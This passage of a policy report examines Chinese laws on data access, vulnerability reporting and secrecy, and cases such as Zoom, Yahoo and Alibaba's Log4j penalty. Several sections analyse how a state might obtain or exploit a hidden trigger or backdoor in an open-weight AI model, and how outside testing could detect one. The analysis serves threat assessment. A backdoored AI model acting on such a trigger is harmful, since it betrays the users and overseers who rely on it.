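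The final text also leaves unclear whether a company with no suitable interface must build one. Orrick's *China Passes (De) Encryption Cyber Law* (2016) describes Article 18 as a duty to provide access to interfaces and keys, which suggests handing over what already exists, but an official could argue that the duty includes building an interface. It is similarly unclear what a company must do about encrypted messages to which it holds no key. SHINE's *China passes first anti-terror law* reports that a Chinese legislative official surnamed Li defended the article as drawing on American and European laws.

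### Whether any of the laws requires a covert change

The table also includes the State Secrets Law, which mainly governs what people may reveal.

| Law | Data disclosure | Content removal | Vulnerability reporting | Covert product change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-Espionage Law | Express duty (Arts. 26, 32, 41); up to 500,000 yuan for refusing access to data | Officials can order removal in cases of espionage or cyberattack (Art. 36) | None, but officials can order a company to fix flaws (Art. 36) | No express duty |
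| Cybersecurity Law | Technical support for police and state security (Art. 30); up to 500,000 yuan | Express duty (Arts. 49, 52); up to 10 million yuan | Express duty (Art. 24); up to 10 million yuan | No express duty; a ban on malicious programs (Arts. 24, 50) |
| Data Security Law | Express duty (Art. 35); up to 500,000 yuan | None | Duty to report data security incidents (Art. 29) | No express duty |
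| Counterterrorism Law | Interfaces and decryption (Art. 18); 200,000 yuan or more | Duty to stop and delete terrorist content | None | No express duty; the legislature dropped the draft clause on built-in interfaces |
| State Secrets Law | Duty to help investigate leaks | Duty to delete leaked secrets | None | No express duty |

Several articles let officials order changes to software. Under Article 36 of the Counter-Espionage Law, if a state security organ discovers a risk of cyberattack, the relevant departments can order internet companies to fix flaws, delete programs or suspend services. In an emergency, the state security organ can order fixes and suspensions itself. Article 25 also lets it order a correction after inspecting a company's programs. These powers exist to remove dangers. An official who wanted to abuse Article 25 might claim that strong encryption endangers national security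 and order a company to weaken it, but it would be much harder to describe a hidden trigger in a model for foreign users as a correction.

Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law would give such an official a stronger basis. It requires "technical support and assistance", which is as vague as the support that the National Intelligence Law requires, but refusing to provide it carries a fine. If an order to train a trigger into a model counted as technical support, the developer could not escape the fine by saying that it had refused but not obstructed. Its best argument would be Article 24 of the same law, which forbids providers of network products and services to install malicious programs and makes no exception for state requests.

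It is doubtful that Article 24 offers much protection. The agencies that enforce it belong to the same state that would give the order. The law also governs networks within China, whereas most of the harm from a tampered open-weight model might occur on foreign computers. A court would also have to decide whether behaviour learned in training counts as a "program".

China's counter-espionage, cybersecurity and data laws contain express duties and fines for data access but nothing comparable for covert product changes. This is only weak evidence that China never orders such changes, because an agency planning secret work has little reason to publish a rule for it. Some governments do publish such rules, as Britain did in its Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, which lets ministers require a company to maintain the ability to remove encryption and forbids the company to reveal the order.

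A state security chief in any of China's nearly 300 cities at the relevant level can approve a data request through a published procedure. An officer who wanted a model altered would have no such procedure to follow and would probably want backing from much higher up. Orders to alter models should therefore be rarer than data requests, though we cannot tell from the statutes how much rarer.

### Approval, complaint and the courts

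The safeguards in the Counter-Espionage Law are fairly detailed. Article 31 requires at least two officers to carry out a data request, show identification and the relevant legal papers, and have the people concerned sign a record. They must also film important searches and seizures. Article 26 forbids them to take more than the task requires, and Article 11 lets them use what they learn only for counter-espionage. The Data Security Law is much vaguer, since Article 35 does not describe its "strict approval procedures". DigiChina noted the same lack of detail in the 2020 draft.

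A company can also complain under the Counter-Espionage Law, as it can under the National Intelligence Law. Article 52, in China Daily's text, lets it report an abuse to a higher-level state security organ, to prosecutors or to the state's supervisory body, but the law does not suspend the disputed demand while the complaint is considered.

Critics object that no independent court reviews a request, and the law does not require a judge to see one beforehand. The head of a state security office, who may well want the data, approves it. Article 68 lets a company seek administrative review within 60 days and then sue within 15 days of the result, but only over penalties, licensing and compulsory measures such as seizures. It does not list demands to hand over data, so a company might have to refuse, accept a fine and then challenge the fine. Even then, on Donald Clarke's account of Chinese courts,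 restraining the state would not be the judge's role.

Not every request for data succeeds. In August 2018, a driver for Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, murdered a passenger after the victim's friends had raised the alarm. Didi had refused a police request for data to locate the car, according to China Justice Observer's *How China's Judicial Authorities Access Data of Internet Companies* (2021). The article summarizes a study by Bei Jinxin, a prosecutor at China's highest procuratorate, and Xie Shu, a law professor. They found that the rules on data access had worked less well than expected because they lacked detail. Internet companies worried about customers' reactions, the cost of answering more and more requests, and leaks after handing data over.

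Didi's refusal shows that companies do not always comply with a statutory duty, even in an emergency. But the request came from ordinary police, three years before the Data Security Law took effect, so the case is a poor guide to how a company would respond to the MSS today.

### A request for overseas users' chat logs

Suppose a city's state security bureau asks a local AI developer for the chat logs of employees at a German machine-tool maker. If the bureau suspects the employees of spying on China, it can use Article 26 of the Counter-Espionage Law. If it wants the company's designs, the request has nothing to do with counter-espionage, but the bureau could still cite national security under Article 35 of the Data Security Law. The developer's lawyer would struggle to show that Article 35 doesn't cover the request, because China's official concept of national security includes the economy.

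The users' nationality would not help, because neither article exempts foreigners' data. Storing the logs in Singapore might help a little, since the Data Security Law mainly applies to data handling in mainland China. But "handling" includes providing data, and an engineer who retrieved the logs from an office in China and gave them to the bureau would arguably be handling them there. The developer also could not claim to keep no records, because Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires it to keep network logs for at least six months, although these need not include what users typed.

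The head of the bureau approves the request, and two officers bring the papers. The developer can check them, ask the officers to narrow the request, and complain to a higher office. If it refuses outright, it risks a fine of up to 500,000 yuan and trouble with the regulators who license its products. Handing over the logs takes an afternoon, and the German company is unlikely to find out, so the developer will very probably comply. If German prosecutors later asked for the same logs, the developer would need official Chinese approval to provide them.

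### Why a company could not reveal an order

Article 8 of the Counter-Espionage Law requires companies and citizens to keep secret what they learn about counter-espionage work. Under Article 60, someone who reveals state secrets about that work faces up to ten days' detention and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan, or prosecution if the leak amounts to a crime. The data duties in the Data Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law do not include a duty of secrecy, so a routine police request is not automatically secret.

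Officials can make an order from the Ministry of State Security (MSS) secret. The State Secrets Law allows them to classify matters that affect national security and interests, including security operations and criminal investigations. The Criminal Law punishes anyone who illegally gives state secrets to foreigners with up to life in prison, and allows the death penalty if the harm is especially grave. An executive who told American customers about such an order would risk prosecution.

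A Chinese company's statement that it has never received such an order is therefore almost useless as evidence. A company that had received one and had to hide it would say the same thing. American companies also receive secret national security orders, but US law lets them publish the number in broad ranges. None of the Chinese laws has a similar provision.

### Outside audits

An auditor sent by a customer to check for tampering would want to see training data and internal messages and to interview engineers. Since 2023, managers who share such material with a foreigner have had to consider whether it relates to "national security or interests". Under the revised Counter-Espionage Law, information that does has the same protection that state secrets already had, according to Pillsbury, an American law firm. The revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, also requires government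 bodies to protect "work secrets", meaning matters that are not state secrets but whose release could do harm. A company that works with the government may hold some of these without knowing it.

Enforcement gives managers and auditors reason to take the risk seriously. In 2023, state security officers raided Mintz Group, an American company that investigates businesses for its clients, and Capvision, which connects investors with industry experts. They also detained several employees, according to Faegre Drinker (2023). Both raids came before the revised law took effect, so investigators were already at risk under the older law. Rules that took effect in July 2024 confirm that state security officers can inspect smartphones and other devices, according to Chinascope's *China Intensifies Anti-Espionage Measures with New Regulations and Nationwide Efforts*. The same article reports that China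 has detained at least 17 Japanese citizens under the Counter-Espionage Law since 2014.

Article 28 of the Cybersecurity Law would also constrain an auditor who found something, because it requires anyone who tests security or publishes vulnerabilities to follow national rules. Serious violations can bring a fine of up to 1 million yuan and the loss of a business licence, and the fine can reach 10 million yuan if the damage to cybersecurity is exceptionally severe. A Chinese testing firm would therefore have good reason to report its findings to the authorities and not publish them.

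These obstacles matter less for an open-weight model than for most other products, because a foreign laboratory can test it without asking the developer or travelling to China. But a laboratory that found a trigger would still lack the training records and witnesses that could show who put it there.

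## How the vulnerability-reporting rules work

Since September 1, 2021, a company that provides software or hardware in China has had two days to tell the government about any security flaw it learns of in its products. The duty comes from the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security (MPS) issued that July to add detail to the Cybersecurity Law's general duty to report flaws. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a guide to current law, still lists the two-day limit. The regulations specify what a company must hand over, to whom and by when, which makes them far more exact than the intelligence law.

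### What companies and researchers must do

Suppose an engineer at a Chinese router maker finds that a malformed message lets a stranger take over the device. Duan and Xie (2021) describe the company's duties in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. It must verify the flaw immediately, assess the possible damage and arrange a timely repair. Within two days it must report the flaw through MIIT's platform. If the flaw is in another supplier's component, it must tell that supplier, and if customers need to install an update, it must warn them and help them do so. Because the repair has no fixed deadline, MIIT will often know about a flaw before anyone can fix it.

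Dakota Cary, an American analyst of Chinese hacking, obtained a copy of the reporting form and described it in The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*. It has fields for the product, its manufacturer, whether anyone else knows about the flaw, and exactly how to trigger it. The company can choose to upload proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates a working attack. Even without the code, a carefully completed form saves an attacker a good part of the work.

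Independent researchers have more freedom than many accounts suggest. In their summary of the rules, Duan and Xie list no duty for researchers to tell the government about flaws, and they describe the rules as only encouraging people outside the company to report. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, wrote instead that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. A researcher may tell the product's maker and nobody else, even if the maker is foreign, as Schneier also noted. But a maker that does business in China must then file its own report, so MIIT should still learn of the flaw if the maker obeys.

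The rules are stricter about what researchers may publish. Researchers may not reveal a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, unless they assess it jointly with the maker and report to MIIT and the MPS, which then handle publication. They may not release attack tools or exaggerate a flaw's severity, and they need police approval to publish during major national events. They may not give undisclosed details to any foreign person or organization except the product's maker.

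Some of these rules resemble good practice elsewhere. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's researchers usually give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. That deadline gives the company a reason to hurry, but a researcher in China cannot threaten to publish if a company ignores their report.

| Who | Report to MIIT | Other main duties | Fines in the 2021 rules |
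|---|---|---|---|
| Product makers | Required within two days | Repair the flaw; warn suppliers and users | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan; 10,000 to 100,000 for the manager in charge |
| Network operators | Not required | Verify and repair flaws in their own systems | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; up to 1 million for critical infrastructure |
| Researchers and others who collect or publish flaws | Not required, unless they want to publish before a repair | Do not publish early or share details abroad, except with the maker | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; possible loss of licence |

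Officials first order an offender to correct its behaviour, and impose these fines if it refuses or if serious harm follows. The Cybersecurity Law now allows much larger fines for breaking its own reporting duty.

### From MIIT to the MSS

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traces what happens after a company files a report. MIIT does not publish the report, but Article 7 of the regulations requires the ministry to share it with the MPS and with CNCERT/CC, China's national team for responding to cyberattacks. CNCERT/CC runs its own database and passes reports to partner organizations, which are supposed to use them to protect their customers. These partners include the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS) and Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that Cary and Del Rosso connect to the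 hack of Anthem, an American health insurer.

A report of a flaw in the router could therefore pass from the manufacturer to MIIT, then to CNCERT/CC, then to an MSS office, without any intelligence officer having to contact the company. Cary and Del Rosso documented each step using published rules and membership lists. They could not establish how soon MIIT passes reports on, or whether every partner sees every report. Foreign researchers cannot log in to check, because MIIT's platform is open only in the daytime and only to Chinese citizens with a local phone number.

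Flaws can also reach the MSS more directly. Cary and Del Rosso identified 103 companies on the membership lists of MIIT's databases, and 48 of them also supply flaws to a separate database that the MSS runs. The regulations encourage people to report to that database directly. Duan and Xie's list of recommended recipients includes the China Information Security Assessment Center, an MSS office whose name doesn't mention the ministry, so a researcher could follow the official advice and send a flaw to the intelligence service without realizing it.

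Early access to a flaw is most valuable before the maker repairs it. Cary and Del Rosso cite an estimate by Mandiant, an American security company, that makers took an average of nine days to repair a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019. At that rate, a report filed on the second day would give the Chinese state about a week before the repair appeared. The flaw would remain useful afterwards because many users install updates late, but by then other attackers could learn about it too. With such short head starts, an intelligence service would need the steady supply of new flaws that a compulsory reporting system provides to benefit much.

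Buying from a foreign manufacturer does not necessarily avoid this risk. Cary and Del Rosso found a few foreign firms on a list of companies that submit flaws in their own products to MIIT's database for industrial control systems, the equipment that runs factories and power plants. At least one told them that it received no reports about its products in return, and that reports from China had fallen sharply. Cary later said that a local branch of that company had decided to comply. Other firms may interpret the law differently, and Cary personally doubts that regulators could force Microsoft or Apple to cooperate fully.

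CNCERT/CC used to publish a few hundred industrial flaws a year in its database, but it published only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso suspect that MIIT is not telling manufacturers about flaws that others report. If it were, they argue, the manufacturers would issue patches and CNCERT/CC would then publish the flaws. The foreign firm's experience supports this. But CNCERT/CC may also have neglected its database because MIIT's new one had made it redundant, and Cary and Del Rosso see signs of a turf war between the agencies. A general collapse in Chinese research is a less likely explanation. Scott and colleagues looked for one in data from several companies and open-source projects, but the rules had a smaller and less consistent effect than they had expected.

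### The MSS's own database

The MSS runs the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD). Private security companies apply to become its "technical support units", and their number grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. A top-tier company must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the commitments of all the members and calculated that the MSS should receive at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. The MSS does not publish how many the companies submit. No rule requires a company to join, so this help is voluntary, at least formally.

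*China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, published in 2017 by the American security company Recorded Future, is the main statistical test of whether the MSS abuses its control of the database. It compares how quickly CNNVD and the equivalent American database listed 17,940 flaws that became public between September 2015 and September 2017. CNNVD was usually faster, averaging 13 days against 33. But the researchers found 268 exceptions, which the American database listed within six days and CNNVD took more than 28 days to list. Severe flaws made up 43% of these exceptions but only about a third of all flaws. Chance would produce a difference that large about once in 6,000 tries.

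Some groups of flaws showed the same pattern. Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, disclosed several flaws on April 5, 2017. CNNVD listed the mild ones after 42 days and the more serious ones after 148. CNNVD also took 57 days to list a serious flaw in Microsoft Office, during which a suspected Chinese hacking group used it against analysts at Russian and Central Asian financial firms.

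Recorded Future's most dramatic result is weaker evidence of deliberate delay than it appears. Of 32 flaws that malware associated with Chinese state hackers had exploited, CNNVD listed only one before the American database did. At its normal rate, it should have been first for about 13. The researchers concluded that the MSS had probably delayed the others. But CNNVD was also first for only two of 13 flaws that tools associated with the US National Security Agency had exploited, and the MSS had no obvious reason to protect American operations. A better explanation for most of the pattern is that the American database lists flaws faster when attackers are using them. If CNNVD treated both groups alike, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about one time in five. CNNVD also listed 30 of the 32 flaws within six days, which would not have helped a hacking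 operation much.

The study is also limited because all 17,940 flaws it examined were already public. Delaying a listing could only keep CNNVD's readers, who are mostly in China, from learning about the flaw through the database. The results therefore provide no direct evidence of what the MSS does with flaws that companies report to it in confidence.

Recorded Future's more incriminating follow-up, *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence*, found that someone had changed the original publication dates in the database. According to iTnews' *China delayed flaw notification to exploit them*, the changes affected at least 267 flaws, almost exactly the number of exceptions in the first study. The changes make interference by the MSS more likely because officials had more reason to falsify the dates if the delays were deliberate, though they might also have done so out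 of embarrassment over an ordinary backlog.

### Alibaba and Log4j

The best-known penalty for late reporting fell on Alibaba Cloud, although the company had behaved well by international standards. On November 24, 2021, its researcher Chen Zhaojun privately told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that Apache maintains and other software uses to record events. By some estimates, the flaw affected one in ten digital systems worldwide. By December 9, Chen had also warned Apache that people were discussing the flaw in online forums. Later that month, MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats, apparently because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

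Scott and colleagues could not determine the legal basis for MIIT's action. An anonymous source told them that MIIT had more likely relied on a clause in the partnership contract, and the Wall Street Journal reported the same. Other outlets cited the new regulations. According to Duan and Xie's summary, the two-day deadline applies to flaws in products that a company provides, but Log4j belonged to Apache. Alibaba Cloud may still have been responsible if its own services contained Log4j, and Cary and Del Rosso think the duty extends to products a company merely uses. Alibaba was also out of favour with Chinese regulators, who had fined it $2.8 billion in an antitrust case that April, and MIIT may have been more willing than usual to make an example of it.

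Alibaba, a leading Chinese company, did not automatically report to the state first, even though the rules had been in force for almost three months. Little pressure was needed to correct this. MIIT did not announce a fine and the suspension was temporary, but Alibaba still promised to improve its compliance. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, which are among the most widely used open-weight models, so the case is direct evidence of how a major AI developer responds to a regulator. However, the request was lawful and easy to meet, and Alibaba had much less to lose by agreeing to it than it would by sabotaging a model.

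The public learned about this penalty because Log4j became a worldwide emergency. Companies may have received similar penalties over obscure flaws without the public finding out.

### Hacking contests

Chinese officials were trying to keep knowledge of software flaws in the country even before the regulations. Chinese teams used to dominate Pwn2Own, a contest in Vancouver that pays hackers for breaking into fully updated products. In 2017, teams from companies including Qihoo 360 and Tencent won nearly 80% of the prize money, according to War on the Rocks. That year the MPS barred Chinese researchers from travelling to foreign contests, and the head of Qihoo 360 said software flaws "should stay in China". China then set up its own contest, the Tianfu Cup.

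A contest can make products safer if the organizers pass the winning attacks to the manufacturers. The Tianfu Cup also seems to have supplied the police and intelligence services with attacks. A 2021 MIT Technology Review investigation, cited by Cary, found that the Chinese government obtained an iPhone attack from the contest within a day and used it against Uyghurs, a persecuted ethnic minority in Xinjiang.

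Leaked chat logs from i-Soon, a company that hacks for the Chinese state, support the same conclusion. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that employees mention a request to the MPS for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council, who studied the logs, concluded that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The request suggests that people in the industry expected the MPS to have the flaws, but it does not show that i-Soon received any.

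The iPhone case is stronger evidence of offensive use than anything in the MIIT system because it links a specific flaw to a specific attack. It involved less compulsion, since contestants entered to win money, although the travel ban had removed their best-known alternative.

### Did the rules lead to more attacks?

The Chinese government presents the regulations as defensive. The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* describes their purpose as finding and fixing flaws quickly, before foreign adversaries can use them against China. MIIT said its 2019 draft was meant to implement the Cybersecurity Law and strengthen the management of flaws, according to DigiChina's translation. The duties to repair products and warn users fit this purpose. Cary and Del Rosso also accept that security companies could recognize attacks before a repair exists if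 they can see early reports.

The European Union also requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities. Its Cyber Resilience Act requires a first warning about a flaw within 24 hours, but only if attackers are already exploiting it. China's rules extend to flaws that nobody has exploited yet, which are the most valuable to an intelligence service.

American officials and companies believe that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states this as fact. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days, and called this a "likely" result of the regulations. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took Microsoft's report as a sign that fears of stockpiling had "likely been realised".

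The timing fits, but Cary and Del Rosso point out that Microsoft had less than a year of data. Several other changes could have caused the increase. Defenders detected a record number of zero-day attacks worldwide in 2021, and most of that year fell before the regulations took effect. The MSS was recruiting more companies to supply its own database. China may also have more people looking for flaws, as DeSombre Bernsen suggested in a Lawfare podcast discussion of a 2025 study of the American and Chinese supply of zero-days.

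A proper test would compare the date each flaw was reported to MIIT with the date Chinese hackers first used it. If the regulations were responsible, attacks would often begin between the report and the fix. Nobody outside the Chinese government has the reporting dates. Researchers could instead check whether Chinese hackers use more zero-days against products whose makers report to MIIT than against similar products whose makers do not. Neither Microsoft's figures nor Cary and Del Rosso's study includes that comparison.

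The MSS very probably uses some of the flaws that companies report under the regulations, because one of its offices has access to them and exploiting foreign software is part of its job. The increase in attacks after 2021 is only weak additional evidence, since it could easily have happened without the regulations.

Microsoft has since acted on the suspicion. It runs a programme that gives security companies in many countries early warning of flaws in its products. In July 2025 it blamed Chinese hackers for attacks on SharePoint, its document-sharing software. The next month it confirmed that it had stopped giving some Chinese members of the programme sample attack code, and that they would get only a general description of flaws, at the same time as the repair. Microsoft said the limits applied to countries where companies must report flaws to the government, and did not publicly accuse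 any member of a leak. A Chinese security company can therefore lose access because the law requires it to report flaws, even if it has done nothing wrong.

Automation could increase the number of reports without any change in the law. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) describes government-backed contests to build programs that find, repair and exploit flaws, and AI models can now do much of this work. A Chinese company that runs such a model on its own code must report each flaw within two days of finding it. Each extra report may be worth less, though, because foreign companies and intelligence services can use similar models to find the same flaws.

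### Flaws in AI models

The regulations plainly cover much of the software around an AI model. If a chatbot app leaks passwords, or a program that loads model weights lets an attacker take over the computer, the company responsible must report the flaw like any other. It is less clear whether the regulations cover the weights themselves. They apply to hardware and software products, and a lawyer could argue that weights are part of a software product. Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, advises managers that the Cybersecurity Law's rules on product security affect their choice of AI models. But none of the five databases that Cary and Del Rosso found on MIIT's platform in 2023 was for AI. Officials would also have to decide what counts as a vulnerability. A phrase that makes a chatbot ignore its safety rules might be a security flaw, or merely a sign of poor quality.

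Suppose the regulations cover weights, and a researcher in Shanghai discovers a hidden trigger in a DeepSeek model. The researcher may tell DeepSeek, which must report it to MIIT within two days. The rules bar the researcher from warning American companies that use the model, and from publishing before DeepSeek has dealt with the problem. A laboratory outside China that found the same trigger could publish immediately, so foreign testing is probably the better source of public warnings.

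Open-weight models are also harder to repair than routers, since many users would keep running copies they had downloaded before DeepSeek released corrected weights. A trigger that reached the MSS through MIIT's partners might remain useful for months or years, compared with about a week of exclusive access to an ordinary flaw. The MSS would have gained a backdoor without asking anyone to create it. Foreign users would face much the same danger as if the state had ordered the tampering, even though the developer would have done nothing worse than obey a published reporting rule.

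The regulations require a company to report a flaw once it learns of it, and then to repair it. They provide no basis for ordering a company to insert one. To carry out such an order, the company would have to create the flaw, hide it from most of its own engineers and preserve it in later versions. Employees who file a report are doing routine work that they may believe protects customers, but they would know that planting a trigger will harm them.

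A request to delay a repair would fall between the two. The regulations require a company to repair flaws in a timely way but set no deadline, so an official could ask it to wait a few weeks while an operation finished. The company would not have altered its product, but it would knowingly be leaving its customers exposed at the state's request. Cary and Del Rosso report no such case. They found that a team at MIIT helps mobile app makers repair flaws, but they could not tell how closely the state is involved in companies' code. If officials do ask for delays, outsiders could look for signs of them in products whose makers report to MIIT, by checking for unusually slow repairs of flaws the ministry already knew about.

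## How the state has obtained data and removals from companies

The fullest public account of Chinese officials putting pressure on a company comes from an American prosecution. In December 2020, US prosecutors charged Julien Jin (Jin Xinjiang), who worked in China for the video-calling company Zoom, with conspiring to disrupt online meetings about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings*. Prosecutors call his employer "Company-1", but Zoom has confirmed that it is the company. In 2023 they added six officers of the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), two officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and a civilian as defendants, according to the department's *Eight Chinese Government Officials Charged*. The ten defendants are at large, probably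 in China, and no court has tried them, so the charges remain allegations.

### Zoom

Zoom received requests from many offices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amended Complaint and Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrants*, which an FBI agent prepared in April 2023, describes demands from local CAC offices, a city propaganda department, the network police in Hangzhou and Beijing, the MPS bureau that handles political dissent, and the Shanghai branch of the Ministry of State Security (MSS). None of the officials charged belongs to the MSS.

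The officials put pressure on Zoom mainly through their control of its access to China. On September 8, 2019, the government blocked the service there, without warning, according to Zoom's *Our Perspective on the DOJ Complaint* (2020). Multinational customers could no longer reach their Chinese staff and urged Zoom to fix the problem. Officials told the company it could resume service once it complied with Chinese law. Zoom's chief executive flew to China in October, and the company submitted a "rectification" plan, promising to move Chinese users' data to China, monitor political and religious content, and name a contact for the authorities. Jin filled that role. The government lifted the block on November 17. Zoom says it never carried out some of the plan, including a system to analyse meetings hosted in China and report illegal ones.

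Jin often cited the continuing threat of another block in arguments with colleagues. In April 2020, Jin reported that officials wanted Zoom to be able to end a meeting within one minute of a demand. After the Tiananmen anniversary that June, Jin passed on a message that the authorities had fined 48 platforms or forced them offline for reacting too slowly.

Zoom had partially complied with official demands well before the block, but this did not protect it from punishment. In May 2018, CAC officials asked its Chinese staff to end the meetings of a Communist Party critic living in New York. Employees moved the meetings to a "quarantine zone", a server with known delays, hoping that the critic would give up on Zoom. They feared that the government would attack Zoom's network, as they believed it had attacked a competitor's. In June, Jin closed about 15 accounts of US-based users who seemed to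 be connected with the critic. The CAC still sent a notice the next month complaining of "harmful political information", and the block followed a year later.

By spring 2020, Zoom had hired a chief legal officer and a chief compliance officer and was cutting off its Chinese employees' access to data stored in the United States. Jin asked American colleagues for help, and some gave it. One offered to let Jin use a computer in the United States that was connected to Zoom's internal systems.

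Prosecutors allege that Jin and others then fabricated reasons to end meetings. Conspirators opened accounts, some in the names of real dissidents, and joined the June 4 commemoration with profile pictures that showed an Islamic State flag or pornography. They reported those pictures to Zoom as violations of its terms. The complaints were in English, although the participants spoke Chinese, and several repeated the same spelling mistakes. Zoom ended at least four commemorations in May and June 2020, most of them organized by people in the United States.

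In May 2020, Jin also gave police officers information about the hosts of two meetings, one of them on an American server. On June 1, Jin forwarded what appeared to be an MSS request about a commemoration held the day before. A US-based employee sent back the host's account details and the names, internet addresses and devices of what seem to be all the participants. Axios' *U.S. charges against Zoom executive highlight tech's China problem* (2020) took the original complaint to show that Jin sent some Americans' data directly to the MSS. The amended complaint shows that Jin received data from that meeting in response to the ministry's request, but it does not document Jin sending the data to the ministry. Also on June 1, another request from the political police led a US-based employee to answer a query about users in Xinjiang by sending Jin about 23,000 account and user IDs. The FBI could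 not establish whether Jin passed those on.

Zoom replied in December 2020 that it had dismissed Jin for breaking company policy and put other employees on leave. It said it believed the authorities had received data on fewer than ten users outside China. It said the Xinjiang data was anonymized and that it had no reason to think anyone had shared it with the government. It said it had stopped selling its service directly in China. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later closed its own inquiry into Zoom's data security and privacy policies without taking action, as MLex's *US SEC closes data privacy probe of Zoom Communications* (2025) reports.

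The case came to light because Zoom had ended the meetings of well-known activists in the United States, who complained publicly. A grand jury subpoenaed the company the same month. American investigators could then read internal messages that no outsider could have obtained from a company based wholly in China.

The evidence is strong for a case that has not been tried. The FBI had server logs, chats and interviews, and Zoom agrees that officials blocked its service, that Jin's actions led to the end of several meetings, and that the authorities received some data. The evidence about the police and the CAC includes Jin's direct exchanges with named officials. The evidence about what the MSS wanted is less certain, because it comes mostly from Jin's messages to colleagues. Jin was often asking them for access or help, and so had a reason to exaggerate the pressure. In one message, Jin wrote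 that the MSS wanted Zoom to sign an agreement not to disclose the ministry's requests, because they mostly concerned politics and would harm China's reputation.

The quarantine zone was a form of removal that resembled a covert product change. Zoom deliberately gave some users worse service and let them think the cause was a technical fault. Jin suggested using it again on June 4, 2020, "as if [Zoom] is having server issues". But employees seem to have devised the method themselves in response to a request to end meetings. It affected chosen accounts on Zoom's own servers, and employees could not have used it to alter software that people had already downloaded.

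The case also shows how much a company's ability to refuse depends on who inside it decides. During the June 3 meeting, the chief legal officer told Jin that Zoom could not apply "Chinese law to other countries". The next day, fearing that China would block Zoom again, the officer authorized action that ended a meeting hosted from New York. Officials from the CAC, the MPS and the MSS kept making requests in 2021, after Jin's dismissal, but the FBI found no sign that Zoom acted on them. By then, Zoom had less business to lose in China and required its American lawyers to approve every government request. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no comparable legal department outside the Chinese government's reach.

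### Yahoo and Shi Tao

An older case provides better evidence about the MSS because the request itself is public. On April 20, 2004, Shi Tao, a Chinese newspaper editor, used a Yahoo account to send an organization in New York notes on a government instruction to the press about the coming Tiananmen anniversary. Two days later, the Beijing State Security Bureau, the local branch of the MSS, sent Yahoo's Beijing office a *Notice of Evidence Collection* (2004). The bureau asked for the account's registration details, all login times, the corresponding IP addresses, and relevant emails since February 22.

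The state used ordinary criminal procedure. The notice cites Article 45 of the Criminal Procedure Law, which let investigators collect evidence, and describes the case as one of suspected illegal provision of state secrets to foreigners. Yahoo's general counsel, Michael Callahan, later told the US Congress that refusing could have exposed the company's Chinese employees to criminal charges and imprisonment.

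Yahoo complied. A court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison in April 2005. Its decision cited information from Yahoo's Hong Kong subsidiary to connect the email to Shi's workplace, according to *Yahoo! Cited in Court Decision as Providing Evidence* (2005) by CECC, a US government commission that monitors human rights in China. A Hong Kong Legislative Council paper records Yahoo Hong Kong's statement that the separate Yahoo China operation had made the disclosure.

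Outsiders learned of Yahoo's role from the court's decision. The notice became public only in 2007, when a copy appeared on Boxun, a US-based Chinese-language website. The Dui Hua Foundation (2007), an American group that works on behalf of Chinese political prisoners, examined the copy and believed it was authentic. The copy is also consistent with the court decision and Yahoo's admission, so the evidence that the MSS obtained Shi's data from Yahoo is about as good as public evidence can be.

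The notice also undermined Callahan's 2006 testimony to Congress that Yahoo "had no information about the nature of the investigation". The notice named the suspected crime, a charge that Chinese prosecutors often used against dissidents. Yahoo's headquarters may not have known what its Beijing office had received.

The Dui Hua Foundation's research manager said in 2007 that police had already obtained Yahoo user information about three dissidents besides Shi. In a later account of the Yahoo cases, the foundation reported that one jailed user, Wang Xiaoning, had received a ten-year sentence in September 2003 after allegedly emailing political writings to hundreds of people.

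### Police and WeChat

Investigators clearly read people's messages on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, but it is much less clear that they get them from Tencent, the company that runs it. In 2018 a branch of the Party's anti-corruption body in the city of Hefei announced on social media that colleagues in a neighbouring city had obtained deleted chats from a suspect. The announcement alarmed users, Mai reported in the South China Morning Post. Tencent replied the next day that WeChat does not store chat histories and that they exist only on users' phones and computers.

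Both statements can be true, because investigators can recover deleted messages from a phone they have seized. A former prosecutor describes this in Pekingnology's *Ex-prosecutor says Chinese law enforcement unable to access WeChat history via Tencent*. Technicians recover WeChat messages more often than any other data, and their success depends on how long ago the owner deleted the messages, how heavily the phone has been used, and how skilled the technicians are. If police could routinely get complete histories from Tencent, they would have little reason to struggle with damaged records on phones. In these cases, police rely on their power over the suspect and don't need to involve the company.

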